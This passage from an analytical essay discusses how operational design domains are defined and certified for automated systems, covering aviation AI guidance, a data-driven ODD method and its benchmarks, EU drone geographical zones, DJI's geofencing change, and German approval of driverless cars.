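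The proportion can be much worse with more parameters. Imagine five loads that share one weight limit, any of which could use up the whole limit alone. Expressed as shares of the limit, each runs from 0 to 1, and together they can't exceed 1. With two loads, the allowed part of the box is ½. A third load turns the triangle into a pyramid, which has a third of the volume of a prism on the same base, so the fraction falls to 1/6. The fourth load divides it by four and the fifth by five:

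½ × ⅓ × ¼ × ⅕ = 1/120

An assessor who approved the five ranges separately would have approved a box that is more than 99 per cent outside the ODD. A tester who picked values uniformly at random from the ranges would get a combination inside the ODD about once in 120 attempts. The size of this mismatch depends on how the parameters are related as well as on how many there are. If the five shares could add up to as much as 4, only 1/120 of the box would be outside the ODD, and the list of ranges would describe the ODD almost correctly.

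### Where the European requirements stand

The European rules for these components are unfinished. In a September 2026 paper for Asia-Pacific regulators, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) lists guidance and proposals but no adopted specifications for AI. It suggests that regulators ask applicants to state the boundaries of the intended operational domain and what the system should not be used for.

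The guidance is a concept paper. Its Issue 02, from March 2024, covers systems that assist people or act under their oversight. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026, but the September paper doesn't mention one. In June 2026, EASA (2026) proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and operations where the human user may be remote or absent. The consultation closed on 12 August.

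Meanwhile, the agency deals with applications case by case. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer report in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that it will not at first accept machine learning in items at assurance levels A and B, the two most demanding in aviation. The industry standard that Kaakai and colleagues' work contributes to has a similar limit. In slides on a draft, SAE International and the European aviation equipment standards body EUROCAE (2025) restricted the standard's first issue to level C and below, and to models that don't keep learning in service.

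Bezzecchi and colleagues also describe how the US Federal Aviation Administration and Collins Aerospace agreed on a way to show compliance for a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude. The network is at level D because the pilot can ignore its advice. Collins had to describe the network's ODD, training data and test results.

According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), EASA's process for checking what a model has learned, called learning assurance, depends on the constituent's ODD, but the agency gives developers no further guidance on defining that ODD.

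### Building the ODD from recorded data

Experts can often state the range of a parameter but may not know how a dozen parameters constrain each other, especially when weather is involved. Christensen and colleagues therefore derive the ODD from data after the fact.

Each record is a point with one coordinate per parameter. Someone first has to label the records as inside the ODD or known to be outside it. The method then sets some of the inside records aside for later and removes repeat recordings of the same state from the rest. The remaining points are the anchor points.

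Every anchor supports the conditions around it, and this support fades with distance. For anchor i, with coordinates aᵢₖ and a width wᵢₖ for each parameter k, the local affinity of a condition x is:

αᵢ(x) = exp(−½ × the sum over k of (xₖ − aᵢₖ)² / wᵢₖ²)

The overall affinity combines all N anchors:

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

The local affinity is 1 at the anchor, 0.61 one width away and 0.01 three widths away. A condition one width from each of two anchors has an overall affinity of 1 − 0.39 × 0.39, or about 0.85, which is higher than either anchor gives alone. The overall affinity always lies between 0 and 1, but it isn't the probability that a flight is safe.

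The widths depend on the spacing of the data. An anchor with close neighbours gets a width of up to √(ln N) times the typical gap between neighbours, or about 2.6 gaps for 1,000 anchors. An isolated anchor gets a much smaller width, so a stray record adds little to the ODD.

The algorithm then uses known outside points to tighten the boundary. The engineers choose a maximum affinity for these points, for example 0.01. The algorithm takes the outside point with the highest affinity, finds the anchor that contributes most to it, narrows that anchor's influence by a fixed factor, and repeats this until every outside point is below the maximum. Christensen and colleagues prove that the process always ends. However, it limits affinity only at the outside points in the data, so an unsafe region with no recorded points may stay inside the boundary.

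The last step is to set the membership threshold, which is the lowest affinity at which a condition counts as inside the ODD. The method sets it using the records it put aside. Suppose there are 999 of these records, and the engineers accept that the ODD may wrongly exclude 10 per cent of good conditions. The method ranks the records by affinity and uses the 100th lowest affinity as the threshold. A new record from the same source then has at most a 10 per cent chance of falling below it.

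This guarantee is useful, but it only limits how often the ODD wrongly excludes a good condition, which makes the aircraft lose a function for a while. The calibration doesn't limit how often the ODD wrongly includes a bad condition, which is more dangerous because the aircraft may then rely on a component that doesn't work there.

The same data always produce the same ODD, whatever order they arrive in, which helps auditors reproduce it. For similar reasons, Christensen and colleagues decided against using a neural network to detect outside conditions. The network would need its own training, assurance and ODD.

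### Results on known shapes

To test the method, Christensen and colleagues used artificial ODDs whose true boundaries they knew. Four have two parameters: a square with a slanted edge, a ring, a pair of discs and a curved band. Another has five parameters. For each shape they drew 1,000 anchors from inside and 100,000 test points from a box twice as wide as the parameter ranges. They compared their method with others that also learn a region from examples of its inside, known as one-class methods. A score of 1 means that a method ranks every inside point above every outside point:

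| Method | Ring | Slanted edge | Curved band | Two discs | Five parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christensen and colleagues | 0.990 | 0.992 | 0.970 | 0.985 | 0.856 |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.983 | 0.997 | 0.882 |
| Kernel density estimate | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.986 | 0.996 | 0.692 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.991 | 0.991 | 0.970 | 0.984 | 0.854 |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.817 | 0.995 | 0.337 | 0.997 | 0.868 |
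| Isolation forest | 0.918 | 0.952 | 0.821 | 0.972 | 0.675 |
| Convex hull | 0.901 | 0.988 | 0.332 | 0.482 | 0.632 |

The new method does well, but the Gaussian mixture, which describes the data as a few overlapping bell-shaped clouds, beats it on all five shapes. Christensen and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They say the method suits a safety argument because it is reproducible and can take outside points into account. However, they measured the effect of reordering the data only for their own method. Order shouldn't matter for a kernel density estimate either, because it is a sum over the data points.

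The convex hull does badly on the discs and the band. It is the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains all the anchors, so it fills the space between the two discs. An engineer who drew a boundary around all the successful flights would make the same mistake.

On the five-parameter shape, the new method wrongly accepts 86.4 per cent of outside points at a threshold of 0.5, because many weak contributions add up to a high affinity when there are several parameters. Calibrating the threshold largely solves this. In a further test on the slanted edge, the ring and the five-parameter shape, the calibrated method rejected between 93.6 and 99.8 per cent of outside points and wrongly excluded close to the intended share of inside points.

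### Collision avoidance

The aviation test uses two prototypes of a system that advises pilots how to avoid another aircraft, one for vertical manoeuvres and one for horizontal manoeuvres. Christensen and colleagues used 622,110 recorded states as anchors for the vertical system and 385,925 for the horizontal one. They checked each ODD on a million test points, half drawn from slightly widened parameter ranges and half from near the anchors.

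When the method classified a point as inside the ODD, it was right more than 99 per cent of the time. But with the threshold calibrated for 10 per cent false exclusion, it identified only 59.2 per cent of the valid points for the vertical system and 46.1 per cent for the horizontal one. These results don't contradict the 10 per cent guarantee, because it applies to new records that resemble the old ones, and many of the test points came from parts of the ODD with no recorded states.

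More records of the same kind probably wouldn't help much. With 5,000 anchors for the vertical system, the method's precision and its overlap with the true ODD stayed within 0.002 of those from the full data. The engineers would need records from new conditions to widen the ODD, and they might have to create those in a simulator.

The researchers also treated part of the vertical system's domain as forbidden: states with at most 300 feet of vertical separation and at most 8 seconds until the aircraft are closest. Excluding this region is a good test of the method, though it would be odd in practice because a pilot needs advice there more than almost anywhere else. The convex hull wrongly accepted 54.7 per cent of the test points in this region. The new method accepted 4.2 per cent without outside points and 0.55 per cent with them.

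### Local independence and other limits

Christensen and colleagues assume that the parameters are independent near each anchor, so their description of an anchor's influence leaves out how the parameters vary together there. The region around an anchor can therefore stretch only along the parameter axes and can't tilt. The ODD as a whole can still have slanted or curved edges, because many anchors together trace them.

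Suppose speed and altitude rise together near an anchor, with a correlation of 0.9. For a condition one width higher in speed and one width lower in altitude, the simplified formula gives a local affinity of exp(−1), or 0.37. Including the correlation reduces the affinity to exp(−10), or about 0.00005. The simplified ODD therefore extends into combinations of speed and altitude that go against the pattern in the data. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that more data will not necessarily remove this error.

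They also say that their ODD shows where the data are dense, not where operation is safe. If the records include dangerous states labelled as normal, the ODD will include them too. They haven't tested the method with mislabelled records, or with conditions that change between development and use. They see the ODD as one piece of evidence in a larger safety case, alongside expert-written limits, and this seems right.

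### What data could define a legal or social boundary?

The runway camera might be used at an airport with a night curfew, where landings must end by 23:00 unless a delayed flight gets an exemption. The camera would find the runway equally well at 22:55 and 23:10, and the records would contain some landings at both times.

An ODD built from these records would include 23:10, because each late landing with an exemption becomes an anchor. As with the warm air at take-off, the records lack a parameter, in this case whether the flight had an exemption, so an unauthorised landing looks normal. Adding the parameter would separate the two kinds of late landing, but its value would have to come from the office that grants exemptions, because past landings can't supply it.

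The method would have trouble with the curfew even if the records contained no late landings, because it assumes that conditions close to a good one are probably good too. That assumption is reasonable for blur or airspeed, where a slightly worse value usually means slightly worse performance. But a landing at 23:01 is forbidden however many landings took place at 22:59. Laws can also change overnight. If the airport moves its curfew to 22:00, every record from the previous year between 22:00 and 23:00 becomes misleading, even though the camera is as reliable as before.

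Missing records are just as ambiguous. There may be no landings at 05:00 because the airport forbids them, or because no airline wants to arrive then.

If an authority has written its limit down, engineers should put the limit directly into the ODD and keep it up to date, rather than have a method learn it from points labelled as outside the ODD. An airport could use refused requests and fines as such points, but these exist because somebody applied a rule. The same is true of the forbidden region in the collision-avoidance test, where a rule about 300 feet and 8 seconds produced 62,192 outside points. After learning from them, the method still included 0.55 per cent of the region's test points in the ODD, while the rule would have included none.

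Christensen and colleagues propose that two ODDs count as similar if the function produces the same set of outputs in both. This definition would miss legal limits too. The camera software could produce the same runway positions before and after 23:00, so an ODD with the curfew and one without it could count as similar. Christensen and colleagues accept that their definition ignores differences in meaning.

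Data can contribute more where no written rule exists. Residents could report which flights disturb them, and an analyst could estimate how complaints depend on height, noise and time of day. This would describe people's reactions, but somebody would still have to decide whose complaints count and how many are too many. A lack of complaints is only weak evidence that residents accept the flights, since some may not know where to complain.

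In its 2024 guidance, EASA handles privacy through an ethics-based assessment rather than trying to learn norms of this kind from operational data. For this assessment, EASA asks applicants to comply with data protection law, involve their data protection officer and keep a record, such as an impact assessment. It leaves some wider questions, including effects on jobs and democracy, to other authorities to assess.

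## European drone zones, including zones set for privacy

An ODD can include an airport curfew as a written rule, and European drone law already supplies rules in roughly that form. A country can define a volume of airspace, set conditions for flying there and publish both as a data file. It can do this to protect privacy as well as to keep drones away from aeroplanes.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2019) is the legal basis for these zones, which it calls "UAS geographical zones". A UAS, or unmanned aircraft system, is a drone and the equipment that controls it.

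### What a state may require

Article 15 lets states create zones for safety, security, privacy or environmental reasons. Within a zone, a state may:

- prohibit some or all drone flights, set conditions for them, or require authorisation beforehand
- make flights meet environmental standards
- admit only certain classes of drone
- admit only drones with certain equipment, such as remote identification, which broadcasts information about the drone to people nearby

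The article doesn't tie restrictions to particular reasons, so one privacy zone might ban all drones while another only requires permission. EASA (2021) explains that this permission may come from whoever manages the place, such as a park authority or the owner of an industrial site. A zone can also relax the rules. Drones in the EU's lowest-risk category normally stay within 120 metres of the ground, but EASA gives the example of a zone where everyone may fly higher, which is useful for model aircraft.

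The regulation also has privacy rules that apply outside the zones, so a pilot who respects every zone may still break one. Operators must register if their drone has a sensor that can capture personal data, whatever the drone weighs, unless it is a toy. Operators who need authorisation for a riskier flight must confirm in a statement that the flight complies with privacy rules. In the preamble, the European Commission (2019) lists hospitals and prisons among the places sensitive to drones and leaves states free to set further privacy conditions in national law.

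### How a concern becomes a record

Somebody has to decide where a zone begins and ends before a computer can check it, and most of the interpretation happens at this stage, before any drone takes off. The Swiss civil aviation office, OFAC, reserves the right to check and reject zones that other authorities submit. It considers a general norm against disturbing animals or making noise an insufficient legal basis if the norm doesn't specify how to prevent the disturbance or noise. A canton that wants to protect nesting birds would presumably need a rule such as "no drones within 200 metres of this cliff from February to July".

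The standards body EUROCAE has published two data formats for such zones. EASA accepts the older one, which is part of a geofencing standard called ED-269, as a way to meet Article 15's demand for a "common unique digital format". The newer one, ED-318, is EUROCAE's *Technical Specification for Geographical Zones and U-Space data provision and exchange* (2024). U-space is the EU's framework of digital services for drone traffic. The Swiss office based its data model on ED-269 in 2022 and on ED-318 in March 2025. Imoberdorf and Poli (2025), in *Zone geografiche UAS*, document the current Swiss fields, of which these matter most:

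| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Shape | a polygon, or a circle around a point |
| Height | lower and upper limits in metres, measured from the ground, sea level or a reference ellipsoid |
| Schedule | start and end dates, days of the week, clock times or sunrise and sunset |
| Type | prohibited, authorisation required, conditional, no restriction, or subject to U-space rules |
| Reason | one of eight codes, including air traffic, noise, nature, emergency and privacy |
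| Authority | a public or private body, its contact details, whether pilots must ask or notify it, and how far ahead |

The Swiss version allows only one reason per zone, so a hospital that wants both to limit noise and to protect its patients from cameras has to choose the code for one or the other.

Computers can read some of these conditions more easily than others. For a "conditional" zone, the Swiss record refers the pilot to a free-text message of up to 1,000 characters, which could contain a rule such as "cameras off". An app can display the message, but applying the rule requires a person or system to understand it and check whether the camera is off.

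Another Swiss code requires a permit for drones over 250 grams at heights of 120 metres or more. Under this code alone, a 200-gram drone at 130 metres and a 300-gram drone at 100 metres need no permit, but a 300-gram drone at 130 metres does. Weight and height fail the swap test, so the code specifies them together.

### A privacy zone at two times of day

The following record is invented. It uses the Swiss fields to describe a zone over the garden of a rehabilitation clinic:

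| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Identifier | CLN-014 |
| Shape | circle with a radius of 150 metres |
| Height | 0 to 120 metres above the ground |
| Schedule | every day, 08:00 to 18:00 |
| Type | authorisation required |
| Reason | privacy |
| Authority | the clinic's management, three days' notice |

Suppose a photographer wants to fly at a height of 60 metres, 100 metres from the middle of the garden. That position is inside the volume, so the result depends on the time and the permit:

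| | Without a permit | With a permit |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | not allowed | allowed |
| 20:00 | allowed | allowed |

At 20:00, the zone no longer restricts the flight, though the general drone rules still apply. The membership check depends on the drone's position and height, the time, and whether the photographer has a permit. As with the care home's rest hours, the check has to cover the whole flight, not only the take-off.

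Even this simple zone doesn't have product form, because the permit requirement depends on the time. The photographer may fly at 14:00 only with a permit, but at 20:00 without one. Time belongs to the contextual dimension and the permit to the governance dimension, so the rule links two of the five dimensions.

The check doesn't use the reason field, so all four results would be the same if the clinic's zone had been set for noise instead of privacy. The field can help a pilot understand the rule or help an official decide whether the zone is still necessary. Bensalem and colleagues would put privacy in the normative dimension, but the drone has no privacy value to measure in the clinic's zone because the authority has already turned the norm into a volume, a schedule and a permission.

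So the drone doesn't have to recognise a patient or work out whether she minds being filmed. Limits set in metres and minutes also meet ISO's requirement for objective measurements. If the clinic complains about a flight, any investigator who compares the flight log with the zone's record should reach the same verdict. If patients start using the garden until 19:00, the authority can change one field in the record, and no manufacturer has to retest its drones.

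The permit is harder to check because the record lists whom the photographer should ask but has no field for permits the clinic has already granted. The data model has a field that could mark a zone's definition as customised for one operator, but the Swiss version uses only a common definition for everybody. An app that relied on the public file alone would show the same warning to a photographer with a permit and to a trespasser. VDA's release zones for mobile robots don't have this problem, since the fleet software answers each request.

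### Cameras outside the circle

A zone restricts where the drone is, whereas the patients are worried about what its camera can see. Suppose the photographer moves to 200 metres from the middle of the garden, still at a height of 60 metres. The drone is now 50 metres outside the zone and needs no permit from the clinic, but it is only about 209 metres from a patient in the middle:

√(200² + 60²) ≈ 209

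A zoom lens with a 5-degree field of view, recorded across 4,000 pixels, would capture a scene about 18 metres wide at that distance. A face 15 centimetres wide would take up about 33 pixels, which might be enough for someone who knows the patient to recognise her. Yet a drone with no camera would need a permit to cross the garden.

The authority could extend the radius to 500 metres, which would make filming harder but would also restrict flights over an area 11 times as large, probably including the gardens of people who don't object to drones. A condition about cameras would be more precise. Article 15 allows such conditions, but in the Swiss format this one would have to go in the free-text message.

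The record also can't distinguish a relative who films a patient's birthday at her request from a stranger who films her for a website. Some theories hold that privacy depends on who receives the information and for what purpose. If so, restricting a volume of airspace can protect privacy only approximately. The clinic can ask about the purpose before it grants a permit, but it has no such control over a pilot who stays outside the circle or waits until 18:00.

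I think a zone is still a reasonable tool here, provided that nobody treats it as the whole privacy rule.

### Missing and outdated zones

If a zone is missing from the file, the software treats its airspace as unrestricted. The drone's sensors can't reveal the mistake, because the air above a clinic looks the same with or without a rule.

Countries publish their files with different warnings. Luxembourg's open-data portal, data.public.lu, extracts its zones from the official map every five minutes and provides them for geo-awareness only. The Irish Aviation Authority labels the file on its *UAS Geographical Zones* page "reference only", not for navigation, and tells pilots to also check temporary restrictions and aviation notices before each flight. Frequent updates help only if they reach the drone. A pilot who last updated an app in the morning won't see an emergency zone created around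 a fire at noon. Driverless cars have a similar problem with roads that the police have just closed.

The Swiss public file gives an issue date for the whole dataset but not the dates when each zone was created or last changed. An investigator looking into a flight from last June would therefore need an archived copy of the file.

Zones may also overlap, according to the Irish page, and Imoberdorf and Poli leave it to the map's publisher to decide how to display them. If an app showed only the top layer, a green "no restriction" zone could hide a red one. The safe approach is to apply all the restrictions together, as with the care-home robot's limits.

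The common format for zone data also varies somewhat between countries. *UAS Geographic Zones available in the standard community format*, from Italy's drone portal D-Flight, announced an ED-269 file. ENAIRE's *Especificación de intercambio de datos de Zonas Geográficas UAS* (2024), the Spanish specification for bodies that supply zone data, refers to ED-318. Software for both countries may have to handle both formats.

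Even with perfect data, the drone may enter the zone. The regulation defines geo-awareness as a function that detects a possible breach and alerts the pilot, who then has to prevent it. This works poorly for autonomous flight, which the regulation defines as flight in which the pilot can't intervene. An autonomous drone would have to turn back, hover or land by itself, and an alert alone doesn't make it do so.

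### DJI replaces blocks with warnings

The Chinese manufacturer DJI went further than the law required when it introduced geofencing in 2013. This stopped its drones from flying in places such as airports and prisons unless the company lifted the restriction. DJI has since replaced these blocks with warnings.

In January 2024, DJI (2024) began switching to official zone data in ten European countries whose maps met ED-269, including Germany, France and the UK. Estonia, Finland and Luxembourg followed in June. DJI (2025) made the same switch in the United States on 13 January 2025, turning its no-fly zones there into "Enhanced Warning Zones". The remaining EASA countries were due to switch that month. heise online's *DJI no longer wants to prevent drone flights in no-fly zones via software* reported that the affected US sites included power plants, emergency zones and the White House. On 17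 November 2025, DJI (2025) began extending the change to all its remaining markets and planned to close its unlocking service in early 2026.

In a reply to critics, DJI argued that regulators make the operator responsible for a flight and had not made geofencing compulsory in over a decade. The company also had a practical reason, since American pilots could get instant official approval to fly near an airport but then had to wait for DJI to review their request by hand. DroneDJ's *DJI’s global drone geofencing update puts pilots in charge* (2025) put the wait at hours or days, and emergency services had the same problem. DJI had drawn its airport zones from an international template that didn't always match national rules, so its drones sometimes enforced boundaries that no authority had set.

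Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, objected to the change in posts quoted in Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones in restricted areas* (2025). He wrote that there was "substantial evidence" that risk-based geofencing had contributed significantly to aviation safety. He expected the change to matter most for pilots who know little about airspace restrictions. His objection is serious because a pilot who doesn't understand a warning is also likely to dismiss it.

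DJI replied that similar changes in the EU had produced "no evidence of increased risk", but gave no figures. Serious collisions are rare, so a first year without one wouldn't prove much. DJI also argued that remote identification makes enforcement much easier. Commercial UAV News' *Understanding and Contextualizing the DJI Drones GEO System Updates* disputes this, because some of the technology has limits and many older drones probably don't comply.

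The timing of DJI's American policy change made the argument over it worse. Popular Science's *New DJI drone policy could fuel even more conspiracy theories* notes that the change came less than a week after a DJI drone reportedly hit a firefighting aircraft. According to DroneDJ, the pilot later received 14 days in prison, 30 days of home detention and a $156,000 fine. The collision happened before the change, so it isn't evidence that the new warnings failed. But a system that relies on the pilot's responsibility usually takes effect after the damage is done, as the punishment did here.

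DJI could have fixed the mismatch and kept enforcement by having its drones block flights in a zone by default and accept a digital permit from the authority that controls it. The old unlocking licence worked similarly, but DJI issued it. The change may improve protection for privacy zones. DJI described its old no-fly zones as protection for airports and security sites, so they probably didn't cover a clinic's garden, where pilots may now get a warning based on the official data.

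### Rules and data services in 2026

The European Commission's *Action Plan on Drone and Counter Drone Security* (2026), published in February, partly returns to prevention. The EU had more than two million registered drone operators by the end of 2024, about 20 per cent more than a year earlier, and drones had recently disrupted airports and come close to hitting civilian aircraft. The Commission wants to work with states to define zones better and publish them digitally. It also says that U-space services have been introduced unevenly across the EU.

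The Commission plans to work with EASA and the states to assess the technical conditions for future geofencing, which could keep law-abiding operators from accidentally flying drones into sensitive areas. The plan doesn't make such geofencing compulsory. A separate proposal might extend geo-awareness to all drones above 100 grams, and a planned Drone Security Package would extend registration and identification to them. The registration change would have a limited effect on privacy, because operators of most camera drones already have to register, whatever the drone weighs.

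Geofencing would also need a reliable source of permit data. If the official files still record only that a zone requires authorisation, a drone that enforces those zones will block the photographer the clinic has approved, as DJI's drones once blocked pilots with official clearance.

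## Who approves a driverless car and who approves its area

European authorities set drone zones without examining any particular drone. German law on driverless cars also has one authority approve the car and another approve its operating area, but the second authority must assess whether that particular car suits the streets in the area. This makes Germany a useful test of how far cars and areas can be certified separately.

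Germany's parliament wrote the principles into the Road Traffic Act (*Straßenverkehrsgesetz*, 1909) in 2021. An ordinance, the *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), set out the procedure a year later, and parliament last amended it in May 2026. Both texts are on Gesetze im Internet, the federal government's law portal.

### Two permits for one car

Under the act, a driverless car may operate only if it has the required technical equipment, a vehicle permit, an approved operating area and an ordinary registration. The operating area is a defined piece of public road space. A company that wants to carry paying passengers also needs a permit under passenger transport law (Kizilirmak, 2026, *Robotaxis in Deutschland*).

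The Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA) grants the vehicle permit. An authority under state law approves the area, except on federal motorways, where the company that runs them decides. If an area crosses a state border, each state decides on its own part after consulting the other.

| | Vehicle permit | Area approval |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | manufacturer | keeper of the car, usually the operator |
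| Main evidence | safety concept, IT security concept, operating manual, catalogue of test scenarios | digital map of the route network, purpose and conditions of operation, proof of supervision, staff qualifications |
| Question | does the car meet the technical requirements without endangering anyone? | does the area suit this car? |

The KBA picks driving tests from the manufacturer's catalogue to match the intended area. Testers may cause artificial faults, and may take the car into surroundings it wasn't meant for, which directly tests whether it detects that it is outside its operational design domain. The manufacturer must supply other evidence for conditions that can occur in the area but can't be reproduced in a test. Data protection is examined by the data protection authority responsible for the manufacturer, not by the KBA.

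The state authority has to make four findings about the area:

- The car can manage the driving task there by itself, according to its vehicle permit.
- The roads meet the technical requirements in that permit.
- The car neither disrupts traffic nor adds significantly to the risk that ordinary local traffic already poses to people.
- No other public interest, such as protection against noise or fumes, stands in the way.

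The authority also consults the municipality, and it can attach conditions, such as a temporary ban on carrying passengers or goods.

The first two findings rely on the vehicle permit, so the certification isn't fully separate. The KBA's permit has to record what the car needs from a road, and the state authority checks whether a particular road provides it. In a rule on foreign permits, the ordinance calls the general conditions a car can handle its "abstract operating area". This is close to an ODD, whereas the approved area is a specific geographic area.

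The arrangement still saves work. If five car models might run in 40 towns, testing every model fully in every town would take 200 examinations. If vehicles and areas were examined entirely separately, five vehicle examinations and 40 area examinations would be enough. German law falls between the two. State authorities may have to decide on up to 200 pairs of model and town, but they don't have to repeat the KBA's tests for each one. The law also lets officials who know a town decide about its streets, much as a care home decides whether a robot may work on its site.

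Losing either approval ends the operation. The state authority must revoke the area approval if the KBA revokes the vehicle permit or if the car drives itself outside the area. The car must detect the edge of the area on its own and bring itself to a minimal risk condition, which the act defines as stopping in the safest place possible with the hazard lights on.

### Two standards of acceptable risk

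The two authorities measure risk differently. For the KBA, the car must not endanger life and limb at all, and the tests must be capable of showing that it is safer than a car with a human driver. The state authority compares the car with ordinary local traffic. According to a parliamentary paper, Deutscher Bundestag (2023), the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the states, added this comparison to the government's draft.

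The comparison can have the odd result that an authority accepts a car on one route but rejects it on another where it would injure people at the same rate. For example, a car might injure two people per 10 million kilometres on both a quiet residential street and a busy main road. If human drivers injure one person over that distance on the street and four on the main road, the car would double the usual risk on the street and halve it on the main road.

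This makes sense if the car replaces trips people would otherwise have driven. But if it attracts passengers who used to take the tram, it adds two injuries on the main road and prevents none. The ordinance doesn't require the authority to assess which of these is likely.

### Rehearsals instead of a regular service

Following a robotaxi service through both steps would best show how they fit together. In September 2026, however, Kizilirmak wrote that Germany had no regular service comparable to those in the United States and China, and that most German projects were still trials or pilots. Waymo had just announced test drives in Munich and planned a public service for late 2027.

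For trials, only the KBA's permit is needed, but a qualified person must be on site to supervise the driverless function and override it if necessary. According to *Momenta Receives Nationwide L4 Testing Approval from the German KBA*, the Chinese company Momenta may test its robotaxis on urban roads throughout Germany, without being limited to particular cities or routes. The supervisor makes up for many of the shortcomings an area approval would check for, so a successful trial is only limited evidence that the same car could drive there without an on-site supervisor.

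The IMoGer project in Braunschweig is applying for an area approval for a vehicle that carries both goods and passengers around one neighbourhood. It ran into a problem at the trial stage because, as Fischer (2025) points out, the rules require a person to be able to override the system on the spot, but the vehicle's driving platform has no driver's position. Fischer proposes starting with a version that has one, and having the KBA, the state authority and a technical inspection service follow the project together.

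To assess the area, Fischer and Hartmann simulate what the vehicle's sensors would detect along the route and look for stretches that could be critical. The results can support the application or show where the vehicle needs support from the infrastructure. Suppose the simulation found a junction where parked vans hide cyclists. The town could remove the parking spaces or install a roadside sensor, the operator could remove the street from its map, or the manufacturer could lower the car's speed there. No single approver controls all of these remedies, which is a good argument for Fischer's joint approach.

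The KBA, the state of Baden-Württemberg, two transport industry associations and the association of TÜV inspection bodies have also simulated the area approval process. They had to leave out the test drive because they had no vehicle, according to a letter in Lobbyregister's *Simulationsprojekt Überprüfung einer Realfahrt im Rahmen der Betriebsbereichsgenehmigung* (2026). AUTO BILD's *Autonomes Fahren* describes how the TÜV association simulated that drive in Berlin on 9 June 2026 with EDGAR, a research car from the Technical University of Munich. These exercises didn't give any car permission to operate. They also tested the steps on different occasions, whereas most of the difficulty is likely to arise when one real car and one real area have to satisfy both authorities.

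Area approval may not be the main reason for the delay. *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), reviewed studies and industry statements and concluded that the biggest obstacle appears to be the lack of harmonised international rules, without which manufacturers can't sell enough cars outside Germany.

### International rules for the car

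A UN vehicle standards forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems on 24 June 2026. According to Global Issues' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the manufacturer has to:

- run an audited safety management system for the whole life of the driving system
- show that its test environments, including simulations, are credible
- demonstrate that the system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human
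- monitor and report how the cars perform after they go into service
- fit a device that records safety-relevant data

These duties concern the car and its maker, so they can harmonise much of what the KBA examines but don't replace a decision about a particular street. Under Germany's act, a driverless car needs an approved area regardless of where its technical approval comes from.

Some traffic rules also differ between countries. The manufacturer has to show that its system complies with traffic rules in simulations, on test tracks and on real roads, but evidence that a car obeys the rules in Japan doesn't show that it will obey those in Germany. The ODD therefore has to specify the country, or the manufacturer has to give the system the other country's rules and show that it follows them too.

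EU Regulation 2022/1426 allows a manufacturer to obtain one approval that is valid throughout the Union. According to the research service, Level 4 cars can so far use this route only in small series of up to 1,500 vehicles. The European Commission justified the limit partly by saying that few such vehicles would be available.

An EU approval can replace the German vehicle approval more easily than the German area approval. The simulated process in Baden-Württemberg treated area approval as a matter for both the German ordinance and the EU regulation.

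### Does approval move the experiment onto the road?

Magnus Eriksson, a researcher at Lund University, criticises the EU approach in *A Laboratory on the Road* (2026). The paper starts from the problem that nobody can fully verify in a laboratory how a driverless car will behave in traffic, because some of its behaviour emerges only from interactions in an open environment.

Eriksson finds that the EU regulation responds by using ODDs to limit where the cars drive, testing how the whole system behaves in scenarios instead of how its parts work, and relying more on road tests and surveillance after sale. In Eriksson's view, this removes the boundary between testing and deployment. The approval process never resolves the uncertainty, and the public become subjects in an experiment that continues after the cars go on sale.

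Suppose human drivers seriously injure one person per 10 million kilometres. An equally dangerous driverless car would have a probability of exp(−D/10) of driving D million kilometres without seriously injuring anyone. This falls to 5 per cent at about 30 million kilometres, so a manufacturer would need roughly that distance without a serious injury to show with 95 per cent confidence that its car is safer than human drivers. A test fleet of 100 cars, each driving 60,000 kilometres a year, would take five years to cover that distance, and the manufacturer would probably have changed the software many times by then.

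A fleet of 1,500 cars would cover the same distance in four months. Selling the cars therefore produces evidence much faster than testing them, but it exposes more people to them.

A narrow ODD reduces the scale of this experiment but does not end it. A car that drives only in daylight at 30 km/h can do less harm if its makers have missed something, and they can find its faults before allowing it to drive faster. But the evidence they collect applies mainly to slow driving in daylight, so some of the uncertainty returns each time they widen the ODD.

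It is harder to say what should follow from Eriksson's argument. Waiting for certainty would mean never approving a driverless car. We don't demand certainty from new human drivers, who pass a short test and then learn on public roads. But the comparison is limited because a software fault could affect all 1,500 cars, while a novice's bad habit affects only one.

Consent is the more serious difficulty. Unlike passengers, who can take another taxi, pedestrians can't choose which cars they meet. Germany's area approval gives them at least an indirect voice, because the authority must consult their municipality. But the ordinance's only example of a condition, an initial ban on carrying passengers or goods, protects passengers more than pedestrians.

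An experiment on the public also needs a rule for when to stop, and Germany's is unclear. The ordinance requires the KBA to revoke a vehicle permit if danger to life or limb can't be ruled out. Taken literally, this would apply to every car. The KBA must use a higher threshold in practice, and it would be better to publish it before the first serious accident than to work it out afterwards.

### The state of the occupants and the car

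China's national standard GB/T 45312-2025 covers the people in the car and the car itself, as well as the road and traffic conditions discussed so far. It groups them under the term "operational design conditions", which ISO's annex also uses. The "GB/T" prefix means that the standard is recommended, not compulsory.

A Chinese car blog, 车圈寻访社 (2026), in *自动驾驶汽车的设计运行条件具体指什么？*, summarises it. A blog's summary is weaker evidence than the standard's own wording, so the details need some caution:

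| Group | Examples in the blog |
|---|---|
| Environment | road type, potholes, temporary roadworks, visibility between 200 and 500 metres |
| Occupants | the driver's attention and posture, seat belts |
| Vehicle | speed between 0 and 100 km/h, health of the sensors and the detailed map |

The manufacturer must declare whether each element on the standard's list is permitted. The system must recognise permitted elements and keep driving. If an element isn't permitted, the system must either not start or leave automated driving safely.

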